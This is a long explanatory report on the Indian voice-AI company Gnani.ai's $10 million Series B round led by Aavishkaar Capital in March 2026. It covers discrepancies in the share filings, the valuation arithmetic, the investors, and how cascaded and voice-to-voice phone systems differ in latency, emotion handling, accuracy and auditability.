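# Gnani.ai's $10 million Series B from Aavishkaar Capital

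## The announcement and the companies behind it

Gnani.ai, a company in Bengaluru, India, makes software for talking with people by phone. Banks, insurers and other large firms use it to answer customers' calls and make their own, often in Indian languages. On 31 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $10 million. Aavishkaar Capital, an Indian fund manager that looks for social or environmental benefit as well as profit, led the investment, and Info Edge Ventures, already a shareholder, joined it.

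In a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Gnani.Ai Raises $10 Mn in First Tranche of Funding Round*, the company called the deal a "Series B" investment and the "first close" of a larger round. In a venture funding round, a young company raises money by selling investors new shares, which give them part ownership. Series A is usually the first large round and Series B the second, though no law defines the terms. At a first close, the first investors commit their money while the round stays open to others. Ganesh Gopalan, the chief executive, told Padmanabhan that more investors might still come in (*Gnani.ai raises $10 million in funding from Aavishkaar Capital*, 2026).

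Indian companies report money in crore. One crore is ten million and one lakh is a hundred thousand. At the exchange rate of March 2026, $10 million was about Rs 94 crore, and Rs 1 crore was a little over $100,000. The Indian financial year runs from April to March and is named after the year in which it ends, so FY25 means April 2024 to March 2025. The announcement came on the last day of FY26, so the latest full-year accounts available were for FY25, which had ended a year earlier.

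### What the money is for

Gnani.ai said it would use the money to expand globally, improve its "agentic" AI, build more products for particular languages and industries, and hire for its engineering and product teams. Aavishkaar's own release, which appears in StartupTalky's *Aavishkaar Capital Backs Gnani.ai in USD 10 Million Series B Round*, gives the same list but with "generative" in place of "agentic". Generative AI is software that produces text, speech or images. An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out steps, such as looking up an account or booking a payment. Entrepreneur India's *Aavishkaar Capital Invests USD 10 Mn in Gnani.ai* (2026) also has "generative", while the legal news site Bar & Bench's *Fox & Mandal, VERTICES PARTNERS, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas act on Gnani.AI* has "agentic". Probably nobody meant anything by the difference, which suggests that both companies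 were using the words loosely.

Gopalan gave Padmanabhan a narrower account of how the company would use the money. It would go into research and closer work with customers in Japan, the Far East, West Asia and the United States. He also called the company "adequately funded" and said it had made an operating profit in FY25 (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). By his account, the company raised the money to grow rather than to survive. Neither release gives an amount for any purpose, so outsiders cannot check later whether the company spent the money as planned.

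The first visible spending after the round was on senior staff. ChannelDrive's *Gnani.ai Drives Growth with Strategic Leadership Hires* lists eight senior appointments over two months following the round. They cover marketing, product marketing, international partnerships, sales to banks and insurers, product management, delivery, human resources, and work for government bodies. None has a research or engineering title. The company may well have hired engineers at lower levels without announcing it, but the senior hires that followed the round expanded its commercial side.

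### How the deal became public

Investors' interest in Gnani.ai was public before the announcement. On 17 February 2026, on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit, a large AI conference, Gopalan said that the company was talking with several funds, but declined to give a size, a valuation or a date (Padmanabhan, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). Gnani.ai had just unveiled a new voice-to-voice system under the Indian government's AI programme, so it was seeking money while attracting unusual attention.

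On 30 March, Entrepreneur India's *Gnani.ai Raises INR 68 Cr Funding Led by Aavishkaar Capital* reported from regulatory filings that the board had approved issuing 1,647 compulsorily convertible preference shares to raise Rs 68 crore, or about $7.17 million. Indian venture investors commonly buy these shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares and must later convert into them. A day later, the company announced a $10 million round, or Rs 94 crore, which is Rs 26 crore more than the amount reported from the filings.

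Accounts of the announcement also differ on who supplied the $10 million. Padmanabhan attributed the whole sum to Aavishkaar, with Info Edge Ventures adding an undisclosed amount. Bar & Bench reported $10 million as the combined total from both investors. Info Edge was plainly a party to the transaction, since each of the three companies had its own law firm (Fox & Mandal for Gnani.ai, Vertices Partners for Aavishkaar, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas for Info Edge Ventures).

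The company made further announcements later in 2026. In June it launched Prisma v2.5, a speech-to-text model. In October the company, by then calling itself Gnani AI, extended Ascent, its programme for partner firms, to the Middle East (Gnani AI, 2026). In November it signed an agreement with the Karnataka state government to train 1,000 students in voice and agentic AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Gnani AI signs MoU with Karnataka govt; to train 1,000 students* (2026).

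### Gnani.ai

Gnani Innovations Private Limited, the company's legal name, is pronounced "Gyaa-ni". Ganesh Gopalan and Ananth Nagaraj founded it in 2016. Gopalan told Pulse 2.0's *Gnani.ai* that they had worked together at the chip maker Texas Instruments and chose voice because it still looked like a large unsolved problem. Gopalan had also held leadership posts at IBM. When AI Time Journal published *Interview with Ananth Nagaraj, Founder of Gnani.ai* in 2019, Gopalan had more than 25 years in the industry and Nagaraj had more than ten, some of them leading teams in signal processing, the mathematics of measuring and cleaning up signals such as sound. The company's profile page, *We Build Voice AI that Works in the Real World*, also lists Bharath Shankar, who runs product and engineering, as a co-founder, but the funding announcement names only Gopalan and Nagaraj.

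The original case for the business was based on literacy and language. An early profile by the chip company NVIDIA, whose start-up programme Gnani.ai had joined, compared a forecast of more than 600 million Indian smartphone owners by 2020 with 125 million English speakers. Nagaraj argued that translation alone would not help everyone, since many people can speak their own language but do not read it easily. The firm then had speech tools for ten Indian languages. It had begun collecting its own recordings in 2017, and Gopalan told The Mainstream (2026) that the aim was to cover every district of India.

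Gnani.ai's paying customers have been large companies, especially financial ones. Lenders use the software to sign up borrowers, chase late payments and answer questions. Other clients come from telecoms, health care, car making and government. Gopalan has said that 80 to 90% of the company's work is in India's second- and third-tier cities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Voice AI is Reshaping BFSI in India*. The people who talk to the software, who did not choose it, therefore often live in smaller cities.

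The repeated figure of "over 200" customers is uncertain. In July 2024 the founders told Abrar (2024), for *Gnani.ai on a mission to enhance customer experience using voice-first AI*, that they had more than 100 customers in India and the United States. In February 2026 Gopalan said the company had more than 200, including over 100 added since April 2025. If both statements are accurate, it had roughly 100 customers in April 2025, so in the previous nine months it either gained few customers or lost about as many as it gained. On the day of the funding announcement, Gopalan put the figure at "over 150-200".

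The company also claims to handle more than 30 million voice interactions a day. That averages about 350 a second in total, or 150,000 a day for each of 200 customers. This is a great deal of telephone traffic if an interaction is a whole call, but much less if it is one exchange within a call. The funding announcement does not define "interactions", and the later notice of the eight appointments uses "calls" instead.

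### What a language model adds to a phone system

Most systems of this kind chain together three pieces of software. The first, speech-to-text (also called automatic speech recognition), transcribes the caller's words. It typically splits the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures which frequencies are present in each slice, and works out the most likely string of words. The second is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it interpret loosely phrased requests and write replies. The third, text-to-speech, turns the written replies into a synthetic voice.

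Older phone systems worked without a language model. A caller pressed 1 for balances and 2 for loans, or spoke a keyword from a fixed list, and heard a recording. Those menus had no option for a borrower who says, half in Hindi and half in English, that she has paid some of this month's instalment and will pay the rest when her salary arrives. A language model can work out that she is promising a part-payment and ask her for the date, and with access to the lender's records it can enter the promise there. But it can also produce a fluent sentence that is false, such as a wrong balance or a concession that the lender never offered.

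Gopalan's more ambitious plan is to replace the chain with a single voice-to-voice model, which takes in speech and produces speech. He told Pulse 2.0 that the company had already shown one such model at NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose. Inya VoiceOS followed in February 2026 as a research preview ahead of a larger model, according to Outlook Business.

Gnani.ai often changes its product names. The oldest set appears on a partner page at the chip maker Intel: assist365 for automated conversations, aura365 for analysing calls, and armour365 for voice biometrics, which means checking a caller's identity by voice. Inya.ai, a later platform, lets clients build their own AI agents without writing code. Clients can run it on Gnani.ai's models or on those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or Google. Outlook Business listed one set of names for the underlying models at the time of the funding round.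 The models had another set by June 2026, when Business Today's *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5, claims better accuracy than Sarvam, ElevenLabs* (2026) covered the first of them.

| Job | Name in March 2026 | Name from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | Vachana STT | Prisma |
| Text-to-speech | Vachana TTS | Timbre |
| Voice-to-voice | Inya VoiceOS | Warp |
| Language model | "small language models" for single industries | Aion, Evon |

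Each row matches models only by the job they do. A newer name may refer to a new model rather than a renamed old one, so a test result for Vachana can't be assumed to apply to Prisma.

### The investors

Vineet Rai founded Aavishkaar in 2001 to buy early stakes in young businesses. The Duke University case study *Aavishkaar India Micro Venture Capital Fund (AIMVCF)* (2013) describes an economy that was opening up fast while most of the roughly 700 million people in the countryside had seen no improvement in their lives. The firm has since moved towards larger companies. Rai told ION Analytics, in *Aavishkaar moves India impact strategy beyond early-stage deals*, that it had stopped making the earliest investments and now mostly joins Series A and B rounds. One group of companies it looks for has revenue of $5 million to $15 million and growth of 70 to 100% a year. Gnani.ai, with revenue of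 about $6 million in FY25, fits by size and had grown faster. Aavishkaar's backers include the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, British International Investment and two Indian state-owned banks. ION Analytics puts its assets under management at $1.45 billion, while Informa Connect's *Aavishkaar Capital* gives about $550 million across eight funds. The larger figure may include other parts of the Aavishkaar Group, which also owns lending businesses. The fifth and sixth funds came to $92 million and $150 million, which is more consistent with the smaller figure. The group had already moved towards advanced technology before Gnani.ai, launching a Rs 500 crore fund for defence and "deep-tech" start-ups with Jamwant Ventures in October 2025, according to Business Standard (2026).

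Info Edge Ventures is the venture capital arm of Info Edge, the listed Indian internet company that owns the job site Naukri. It began in 2020 as a $100 million fund with Temasek, the Singaporean state's investment company, according to the magazine Entrepreneur, and it concentrates on young companies. Info Edge told the Indian stock exchanges in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2023) that a Temasek subsidiary had agreed to supply about half the money in each of the fund's schemes. Info Edge Ventures led Gnani.ai's Series A in 2024. Chinmaya Sharma, a partner at the firm, told Abrar then that Gnani.ai appealed partly because it had been doing the same work before AI became fashionable. Samsung Ventures, the South Korean group's investment arm, had invested before that. A fair part of Gnani.ai's capital comes from abroad,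 although the company presents itself as a builder of India's own AI.

### The terms of the announcement

Much of what Gnani.ai and its investors said in March 2026 depends on seven terms that they left mostly undefined:

- Series B: how much money came in, at what price, and what that price implies about the worth of the company.
- Voice-to-voice: what a single speech model does differently from a chain of three programs, and whether callers would notice.
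- Multilingual: how accurately the software recognises Indian languages on a real phone line. The company's own count of languages runs from 12 to more than 40.
- Agentic: what the software does for a bank or an insurer beyond talking, and how much money that saves or brings in.
- Global expansion: what business the company has outside India, and which competitors it meets there.
- Sovereign AI: in what sense the models are India's own, and what the government contributed.
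- Impact: who benefits from automated calls, and whether they would have benefited without Aavishkaar's money.

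## The size and price of the funding round

"Series B" indicates a round's place in a sequence and very little else. Gnani.ai was eight years old, and had already taken money from Samsung and others, when it announced what it called its Series A. Series B rounds also vary widely in size. Entrackr's *Gnani.ai kicks off Series B round led by Aavishkaar Capital* (2026), which broke the news of the share filing, appeared alongside older reports of Series B rounds that opened with Rs 49 crore for a skincare company and Rs 220 crore for a wealth manager. Finding out how much Gnani.ai raised, and at what price, requires the share filing, the company's accounts and a letter from Info Edge to its shareholders.

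### Money raised before 2026

Samsung's venture arm invested $1.68 million in Gnani.ai in 2019, according to Inc42's *[Update] Exclusive*. By July 2024 the company had raised about $4 million in total, partly from backers such as Lakshmi Narayan and BVR Mohan Reddy. *Gnani.ai raises $4 Mn in Series A round from Info Edge Ventures* (Pathak, 2024) reports that Info Edge Ventures then invested Rs 30 crore (about $4 million), which the company said it would spend on sales and expansion into new regions. Three days before the announcement, unnamed sources had told Inc42 the sum was about Rs 25 crore.

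Indian Startup News put total funding by then at around $8 million. Venture Intelligence's *CX Platform Gnani.ai raises Rs.68-Cr led by Aavishkaar Capital* (2026) gives $5.79 million for the five years to July 2024, but it lists only Samsung and Info Edge as investors, so the two totals are compatible.

Info Edge's *Letter to Shareholders* (2026) lists Rs 40.38 crore invested in Gnani.ai by the end of December 2024, about a third more than the Rs 30 crore announced for the Series A. Info Edge made the first payment on 29 July, the day before the company announced the round. The letter gives only the total, so it doesn't explain the extra Rs 10 crore. Info Edge may have made a second payment that autumn. It may also have bought shares from earlier investors, in which case the extra money went to them and not to the company. The $10 million announced in 2026 may likewise not be all that Aavishkaar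 Capital spent.

### What the company sold

The 2026 filing covers 1,647 compulsorily convertible preference shares (CCPS) at Rs 412,291.79 each. The price per share is so high only because the company has so few shares.

The priority that these shares have over ordinary ones usually matters when a company is sold or wound up. If the business has done badly, the investor is paid before ordinary shareholders. The shares convert into ordinary ones on a fixed date or on an event such as a stock-market listing, so the company never has to repay the money as it would a loan, and the investor still benefits if the business does well. The exact rights depend on the contract, which neither Gnani.ai nor its investors have published.

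Multiplying the two numbers gives:

1,647 × Rs 412,291.79 = Rs 679,044,578, or about Rs 67.9 crore

The filed amount was worth about $7.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, well below the announced $10 million. Rounding and exchange rates can't explain the difference, because the filed amount would equal $10 million only at about Rs 68 to the dollar, and the actual rate was about Rs 94.

### The other Rs 26 crore

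At the same price per share, the missing Rs 26 crore would buy about 633 more shares. The simplest explanation is that the company issued them, or planned to, under a separate board resolution, as start-ups often do. Entrackr described the skincare and wealth-management filings as each apparently part of a larger round, and its headline on Gnani.ai used the words "kicks off".

Investors might also have committed $10 million but paid only part of it by the end of March. Contracts often split an investment into instalments, sometimes with conditions on the later ones. In practice this is much the same as a further issue of shares, because a company normally allots shares once it has the money. A sum promised in March and paid in May would appear as a second allotment in May.

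Another possibility is that some of the $10 million was used to buy shares from existing shareholders. Such a sale would not appear in a filing about newly issued shares. However, nobody has reported one, and the company described the whole sum as capital for its own expansion.

No report of the filing lists who was to receive the 1,647 shares. If Aavishkaar took all of them and Info Edge supplied the rest of the announced total, Info Edge's share would be about Rs 26 crore, roughly two thirds of what it had already invested. That would fit the policy in Info Edge's letter of starting with small cheques and writing larger ones once a company has made progress. But this split is an inference from the arithmetic, and no document confirms it.

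It also depends on the $10 million including Info Edge's money, as Bar & Bench reported, rather than that money being additional, as Padmanabhan reported. In its release, as carried by StartupTalky, Aavishkaar described the $10 million as its own investment, and Entrepreneur India repeated that on 1 April. SCC Times' *Fox & Mandal advised Gnani Innovations Private Limited (Gnani.AI) and its promoters* (2026), a notice about Gnani.ai's own lawyers, supports the combined figure by describing a $10 million round that Aavishkaar led and Info Edge joined.

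The $10 million is more likely the combined total from Aavishkaar and Info Edge. A company announcing a funding round has every reason to give the largest total it honestly can. If Info Edge had added money on top of $10 million from Aavishkaar, Gnani.ai could have announced a bigger round, but it didn't. Aavishkaar may have described the whole round it led as its own investment, a common imprecision in press releases.

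The evidence best supports a first close of about $10 million, of which the filing shows only part. Only Rs 67.9 crore is firmly supported, because no report of an allotment for the rest has appeared.

### Whether more money followed

A company that holds a first close does not have to hold a second. Investors who join later usually do so on similar terms. Some companies disclose how much they aim to raise in total. According to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026), Sarvam AI, another Indian AI company, announced $234 million in June 2026 as the first close of a $300 million round, which left $66 million to raise. Gnani.ai did not disclose a target for its round.

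No later close had become public by early December 2026, eight months after the announcement. The lawyers' notice in SCC Times, dated 14 May, still gave the size of the round as $10 million. Private companies don't have to announce share sales to the press, so a small further sale could be recorded in the company registry without being reported. A large one would probably have made the news, since the company has readily publicised its other dealings. Without a target for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the round fell short or the founders decided they had enough.

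### Valuation before and after the money

A company's valuation in a funding round is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, counting convertible ones as if they had already converted. The pre-money valuation is what the investors and the company agree the business is worth before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds the cash. An investor's stake follows from the second:

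stake = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

Entrackr estimated Gnani.ai's valuation at Rs 818 crore, or about $87 million, up from Rs 204 crore in the previous round. Neither the company nor its investors have confirmed either number. At the share price, a valuation of Rs 818 crore implies about 19,840 shares in total. Entrackr does not specify whether its estimate is pre-money or post-money, which makes a modest difference to the stake.

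| | If Rs 818 crore is post-money | If Rs 818 crore is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | Rs 750 crore | Rs 818 crore |
| Value after Rs 67.9 crore | Rs 818 crore | Rs 886 crore |
| Stake sold for Rs 67.9 crore | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Stake sold if the full Rs 94 crore came in at the same share price | 11.1% | 10.3% |

The post-money reading is more likely. Entrackr gave explicitly post-money values in similar reports on the fintech company Credilio, the finance-software company Bluecopa and the sneaker brand Gully Labs. On either reading, the new investors got between a thirteenth and a ninth of the company.

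Gnani.ai's valuation rose fourfold, from Rs 204 crore to Rs 818 crore, but some of the increase may be the new cash itself. If both figures are post-money, the company's value rose 3.7 times, from Rs 204 crore after the Series A to Rs 750 crore just before the Series B. The value of an existing share would have risen by the same multiple if the company issued no other shares in between, but Info Edge's extra Rs 10 crore makes that somewhat uncertain.

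### Revenue, profit and the price

Gnani.ai's revenue rose 133%, from Rs 23.09 crore in FY24 to Rs 53.87 crore in FY25. Over the same period, the company went from a loss of Rs 0.51 crore to a net profit of Rs 3.19 crore, or about $340,000. Entrepreneur India, Padmanabhan and Venture Intelligence all give the same FY25 figures, but these probably come from one set of accounts, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm them. However, Indian companies must have their annual accounts audited.

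The profit was thin, at about 6% of revenue, which suggests total costs of around Rs 51 crore for the year. Gopalan told Padmanabhan that building almost every component in-house gives the company strong gross margins, meaning that little of each rupee of sales goes on delivering the service, but the published figures don't include a gross margin to test this. The cost estimate helps show how big the round was for the company. Rs 67.9 crore would have covered all of Gnani.ai's spending at the FY25 rate for about 16 months, and Rs 94 crore for about 22. The company also received government-paid computing, which Info Edge values at Rs 177 crore, at no cost to its shareholders.

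A valuation of Rs 818 crore is about 15 times FY25 revenue and more than 250 times FY25 profit. The profit multiple means little for a company that has only just stopped making losses. The revenue multiple is more useful, and it appears to have risen, since the July 2024 valuation of Rs 204 crore was about nine times FY24 revenue. On those figures, the valuation quadrupled because revenue more than doubled and investors paid 1.7 times as much for each rupee of revenue.

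That comparison is unfair to the later round, however, because the Series A came four months after the end of FY24 and the Series B came a year after the end of FY25. Investors in March 2026 would have seen twelve months of newer sales figures that were not public. If Gnani.ai grew by 70% in FY26, the low end of what Aavishkaar looks for, its revenue was about Rs 92 crore and the valuation was nine times that, the same multiple as in 2024. If revenue doubled, the multiple was below eight. The price was as steep as "15 times revenue" suggests only if growth slowed sharply.

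The FY26 accounts would settle this, but no figures from them had surfaced by early December 2026. In mid-June, Shah's *Gnani.ai Turns Profitable* still presented FY25 as the latest year. Indian companies normally have until about the end of October to file accounts for a year that ended in March, so the FY26 figures may already be in the registry but unreported.

### How much weight the valuation can bear

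The price is some evidence of Gnani.ai's value. Aavishkaar had no earlier stake in the company whose value it might want to inflate, and it paid after its lawyers had reviewed the deal. An outside buyer's price is better evidence than a founder's opinion or an existing investor's estimate. Info Edge applies the same test to its own books, typically raising the recorded value of an investment only when an outside investor has paid more or an external valuer decides that the company's performance justifies it.

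Aavishkaar and Info Edge bought about a twelfth of the company, if the filing covers all the shares sold. The valuation applies the same price per share to the other eleven twelfths, which nobody offered to buy. A sale this small needs only one or two investors, and they may well be the ones who think most highly of the business.

The new shares probably also carry better rights than the ordinary ones. Suppose they include the common right to get the purchase price back first, and that someone later buys the whole company for Rs 200 crore. Leaving aside any similar rights attached to older shares, the holders of the 1,647 shares could take back their Rs 67.9 crore, a third of the sale price, while owning about 8% of the company. An equal split would give them less than Rs 17 crore. Converting to ordinary shares would give them more only if the company sold for over about Rs 818 crore. Part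 of the Rs 412,291.79 paid per share is therefore for this protection, so applying the full amount to the founders' ordinary shares overstates what the company is worth. The size of the overstatement depends on terms that remain private, and investors sometimes accept a higher headline valuation in return for stronger terms.

Info Edge has a large gain on paper at the new price. If it bought its entire Rs 40.38 crore stake at the 2024 valuation, the stake was worth roughly Rs 150 crore to Rs 160 crore at the price Aavishkaar paid. Info Edge told its shareholders to treat such interim returns with "a generous pinch of salt", because several of its young companies could still fail after their recorded values had risen. It has made almost all its money from start-ups when they listed on the stock market, and it considers large acquisitions of Indian start-ups rare.

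## Voice-to-voice models and how software holds a phone call

On the day of the funding announcement, Gopalan told Padmanabhan that a single voice-to-voice model would reply faster, capture callers' emotions better and be more accurate than the usual chain of three programs, which engineers call a cascaded system. Whether it delivers those improvements depends largely on what happens in the second or so after a caller stops talking.

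### One turn through a cascaded system

Suppose a lender's software asks a borrower when she will pay, and she answers, "I'll pay two thousand on Friday." The software has to detect that she has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a silence of a fixed length. If the wait is too short, the software talks over people who pause to think, and if it is too long, every reply comes late. Gnani.ai lets each client set the length and recommends longer waits for elderly callers.

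Transcription runs while the borrower is talking, so only her last few words remain to be processed when she stops. *Introduction*, a page of Gnani.ai's developer documentation, gives the delay of its speech-to-text as 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95 in 100 requests take no longer than that. The language model then receives the transcript, its instructions and the earlier conversation, and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The synthesiser starts converting the opening phrase to speech while the model is still producing the rest. Gnani.ai's *Text to Speech* page gives the delay before the first sound as under 250 milliseconds.

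The table below combines those two figures with plausible assumptions for the other stages.

| Stage | Delay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the caller has finished | 500 ms | Assumption |
| Finishing the transcript | 200 ms | Gnani.ai, 95th percentile |
| Producing the first phrase of the reply | 350 ms | Assumption |
| Producing the first sound | 250 ms | Gnani.ai, upper limit |
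| Carrying sound over the phone network | 100 ms | Assumption |
| Total | 1,400 ms | |

A typical turn would be somewhat faster, since the total combines a slow transcript with a slow synthesiser, but it would probably still take more than a second. Gopalan has said that people slam the phone down if a system "even hesitates for a second", according to The Mainstream's *Enterprise voice AI must prioritise low latency and multilingual capability* (2026).

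### The same turn through a voice-to-voice model

Sound is a continuous wave, but a language model works with tokens, which are items from a fixed list. A voice-to-voice system therefore begins with an encoder that turns short slices of sound into tokens. *Moshi* (2024), from the French laboratory Kyutai, details one such design. Its encoder represents every 80 milliseconds of sound with eight tokens, according to *Okay, But Please Don't Stop Talking*, an explanation of the work by the education company DeepLearning.AI. That makes 100 tokens a second, so the borrower's two-second answer becomes about 200 tokens. As text it would be about ten, but the audio tokens carry the sound of her voice as well as her words.

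A single model takes in these tokens and predicts the tokens of a spoken reply, much as a text model predicts the next word. A decoder then turns the predicted tokens into sound. Moshi saves time by running its large network once for each 80-millisecond step and using a smaller network to predict that step's eight tokens. Otherwise the large network would have to run 100 times a second to produce speech in real time.

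Moshi still uses text internally. Just before each piece of speech, it predicts the matching words as text tokens, because Kyutai found that this improved the quality of its language. "Voice-to-voice" describes only a model's input and output, so the term also covers models that rely on text in between.

Long calls use many tokens in this design. Kalpa Labs, a start-up that builds speech models, says in its Y Combinator company profile that the usual rate is 100 to 400 tokens per second of audio. At that rate, a three-minute call takes 18,000 to 72,000 tokens, while a transcript of it might take about a thousand. The model has to keep the audio tokens available to remember how the call began.

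### Interruptions

Up to 20% of spoken conversation overlaps, according to DeepLearning.AI, including interjections such as "okay" and "I see". A cascaded system handles this by running a speech detector while the synthetic voice plays. When the detector picks up speech, the system stops playback, discards the rest of the reply and starts transcribing. It also needs to record how much of the reply the borrower heard. Otherwise, if she interrupted before the software mentioned a late fee, the language model might continue as though she knew about it.

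The detector can't easily tell an objection from a murmur of agreement or a television in the room. Gnani.ai gives its clients a sensitivity setting, but a setting that filters out more noise also misses more soft voices.

Moshi has two streams that run continuously, one for the caller's audio and one for its own. Most of what it generates is silence. Because it never switches between listening and speaking, a caller can say "okay" without stopping it, provided its training included enough recordings of people doing this. By July 2026, OpenAI had brought simultaneous listening and speaking to ChatGPT with a family of models called GPT-Live (Ghosh, 2026, *ChatGPT Launches Real-Time Voice AI That Listens And Speaks*).

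In its launch release for Inya VoiceOS, carried in FinTech BizNews' *Gnani.ai Unveils India's First V2V Foundational Model Under the India AI Mission* (2026), Gnani.ai claims the model can handle overlapping speech and mid-sentence corrections, such as "Friday, no, Monday". The company hasn't explained whether the model runs two continuous streams, as Moshi does, or stops talking when it detects a voice.

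### Whether removing the text stages saves time

In the example above, transcription and synthesis account for 450 of the 1,400 milliseconds. Removing both would cut the delay to 950 milliseconds at best, because encoding and decoding audio also takes time. Shortening the wait for silence from 500 to 200 milliseconds would save 300 milliseconds without changing the design.

The larger advantage of a model like Moshi is that it can begin to speak at any step, so it does not need to wait for a fixed silence. Kyutai reported a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice, far below what the cascade in the example could reach. Gopalan's claim about speed is therefore sound in principle, but much of the gain comes from dropping the fixed wait rather than the text step.

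Cascades can recover some of that time. A small extra model can predict from the caller's words and tone whether she has finished. The language model can also start drafting a reply from the unfinished transcript during the silence and discard the draft if she goes on. With either design, the borrower still has to wait when the software looks something up, such as a balance that the lender's database takes 800 milliseconds to return.

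In Business Today's *Production-ready voice AI, not flashy demos, will define winners* (2026), Gopalan gave a different explanation for slow replies, saying that global providers struggle with latency because they rely on distant data centres. Hosting the software in India would help a cascade just as much as a voice-to-voice model.

### Emotion

The case for voice-to-voice models is clearest on emotion. A caller who says "Fine, I'll pay" may be making a promise, complaining or trying to end the call, but a plain transcript is the same in all three cases. A cascade loses pitch, pace and pauses when it transcribes the speech in its first stage, so its language model can't use them. A voice-to-voice model receives them along with the words.

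Engineers can put part of this information back. A separate program can label the caller as angry or hesitant and add the label to the transcript. For the reply, instructions in the text can control how the synthesiser delivers a line. Gnani.ai sells such instructions, called audio tags, with version 3.0 of its Timbre text-to-speech model, according to *Gnani AI Documentation*, the index of its developer pages. But a label such as "hesitant" carries much less detail than the sound itself, and someone has to choose the labels in advance.

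A model that detects tone may still respond to it badly. It could pick up distress in a borrower's voice and reply cheerfully, or mistake a regional accent for anger. Gnani.ai suggests that government helplines could use Inya VoiceOS to route calls by emotion, which would make such mistakes serious. The company has published no test of how well the model recognises emotion, or of whether callers fare better when it does.

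### Accuracy

At the launch, Gopalan said that Inya VoiceOS delivers "significantly better accuracy than traditional cascaded systems". The argument is that errors accumulate along a chain. If the transcriber gets the key detail right 95% of the time, and the language model handles a correct transcript properly 95% of the time, the system succeeds about 90% of the time. A transcriber that can't distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" also has to output one of them, while a voice-to-voice model can retain both possibilities until the rest of the sentence makes clear which was said.

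However, a single model still has to recognise the same words over the same noisy line. Removing the transcript removes the handover between two programs, but it also makes recognition errors harder to find because they happen inside the model. Gnani.ai suggests that clients collect phone numbers and PINs through the keypad, partly because speech recognition may work poorly with background noise.

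The Mainstream also reported that the company hopes to reduce hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, by using fewer layers. That would help when a bad transcript caused the false statement, but not when a language model makes up a concession despite recognising every word correctly. In a cascade, a program can compare the amount in a written reply with the lender's records before the caller hears it, whereas a voice-to-voice model may already be speaking the wrong amount by the time a check could catch it.

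Reasoning is another weak point for voice models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In May 2026, its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* presented GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning. OpenAI has far greater resources than Gnani.ai, and it still took about nine months to bring that level of reasoning to voice. A company using a cascade can switch to a better text model as soon as it comes out. Inya VoiceOS might well understand callers better than a cascade and still give worse answers to difficult questions, but nobody outside Gnani.ai can tell without test results.

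Gopalan's claim about accuracy is thus the weakest of the three.

### What a bank gets from a cascade

A bank that automates its calls needs to know what its software told people. A cascade produces a written record, because the language model generates its reply as text, which is then converted to speech. When a borrower complains that the software promised to waive a fee, the bank can search the text. It can also see whether the error came from transcribing her words or from the language model's reply, and fix that part. Gopalan told Business Today that a typical AI system is "70% guardrails and 30% functional use cases". Guardrails are checks that keep a system within its rules, and most are easier to write for text than for sound.

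Text also makes it easier to connect a model to other software. To record the borrower's promise, a language model produces a short structured request with the amount and date, and an ordinary program carries it out. Programmers call this function calling. *Get LLM Models*, a page of Gnani.ai's documentation, marks it as available for every language model in its sample list. Text's advantage here is shrinking, because voice-to-voice models can also call functions. OpenAI advertises its newer ones partly on their ability to take action during a conversation.

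Each part of a cascade can also be replaced separately. In August 2026, *Get Transcriber Config* showed clients of Gnani.ai's agent platform a choice between the company's own transcriber, which it recommends for Indian languages, and one from Microsoft, which it recommends for other uses. A bank can change the transcriber for its Tamil callers without changing anything else. With a single model, improving the Tamil requires retraining or replacing the whole model, then retesting it in Hindi.

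A voice-to-voice system can supply a transcript by running a transcriber alongside the call. This adds cost but no delay, since the caller doesn't have to wait for the transcript. Because a separate program produces the transcript, it may not match what the model responded to.

### Inya VoiceOS

At the February 2026 summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated Inya VoiceOS, which Gnani.ai had built under the government's IndiaAI Mission, and Gopalan demonstrated it. The model has 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the launch release, the company trained it on more than 14 million hours of multilingual speech and more than 8 trillion tokens of text, then refined it with 1.2 million hours of task-specific speech. The model's replies are "sub-second" and it supports more than 15 Indian languages, according to the release.

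Five billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 10 gigabytes, so the model fits easily on one data-centre chip. That helps with speed and cost, but the same parameters have to recognise speech, work out a reply and produce a voice. In a cascade, a separate model many times larger can work out the reply.

Fourteen million hours is about 1,600 years of speech. At 100 tokens a second, it comes to roughly 5 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion with the text. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

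6 × 5 billion × 13 trillion = 3.9 × 10²³ operations

A training run on the scale the company describes would take a thousand NVIDIA H100 chips about 11 days at 40% of their top speed. Gopalan told Business Today that the company used more than 1,000 chips at its peak, so it could have done such a run.

The source of the speech is less clear. Gnani.ai had given the figure of 14 million hours for a different model in October 2024, and Business Today reported the same figure in June 2026 for Prisma v2.5, the speech-to-text model. The company may have used one collection for all three models. If so, the collection hardly grew in 20 months, or nobody updated the figure. Gopalan has described the data as a mix of proprietary, public, government-hosted and synthetic recordings, without giving proportions. He has also said the company doesn't train on private or personally identifiable data. Calls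 to banks are full of such data, so they could be a major source only if the company removed it first.

"Sub-second" could mean 200 milliseconds, which would feel immediate, or 990, which would barely pass Gopalan's test. The release doesn't specify whether the company measured the delay over a real phone line, or whether the figure is for typical replies or the slowest ones. The release also advertises 24-kilohertz sound, or 24,000 samples a second. Ordinary phone lines carry 8,000, as Gnani.ai notes on its *Gnani Prisma v2.5* page, so a caller would hear the extra detail only in an app or on a website.

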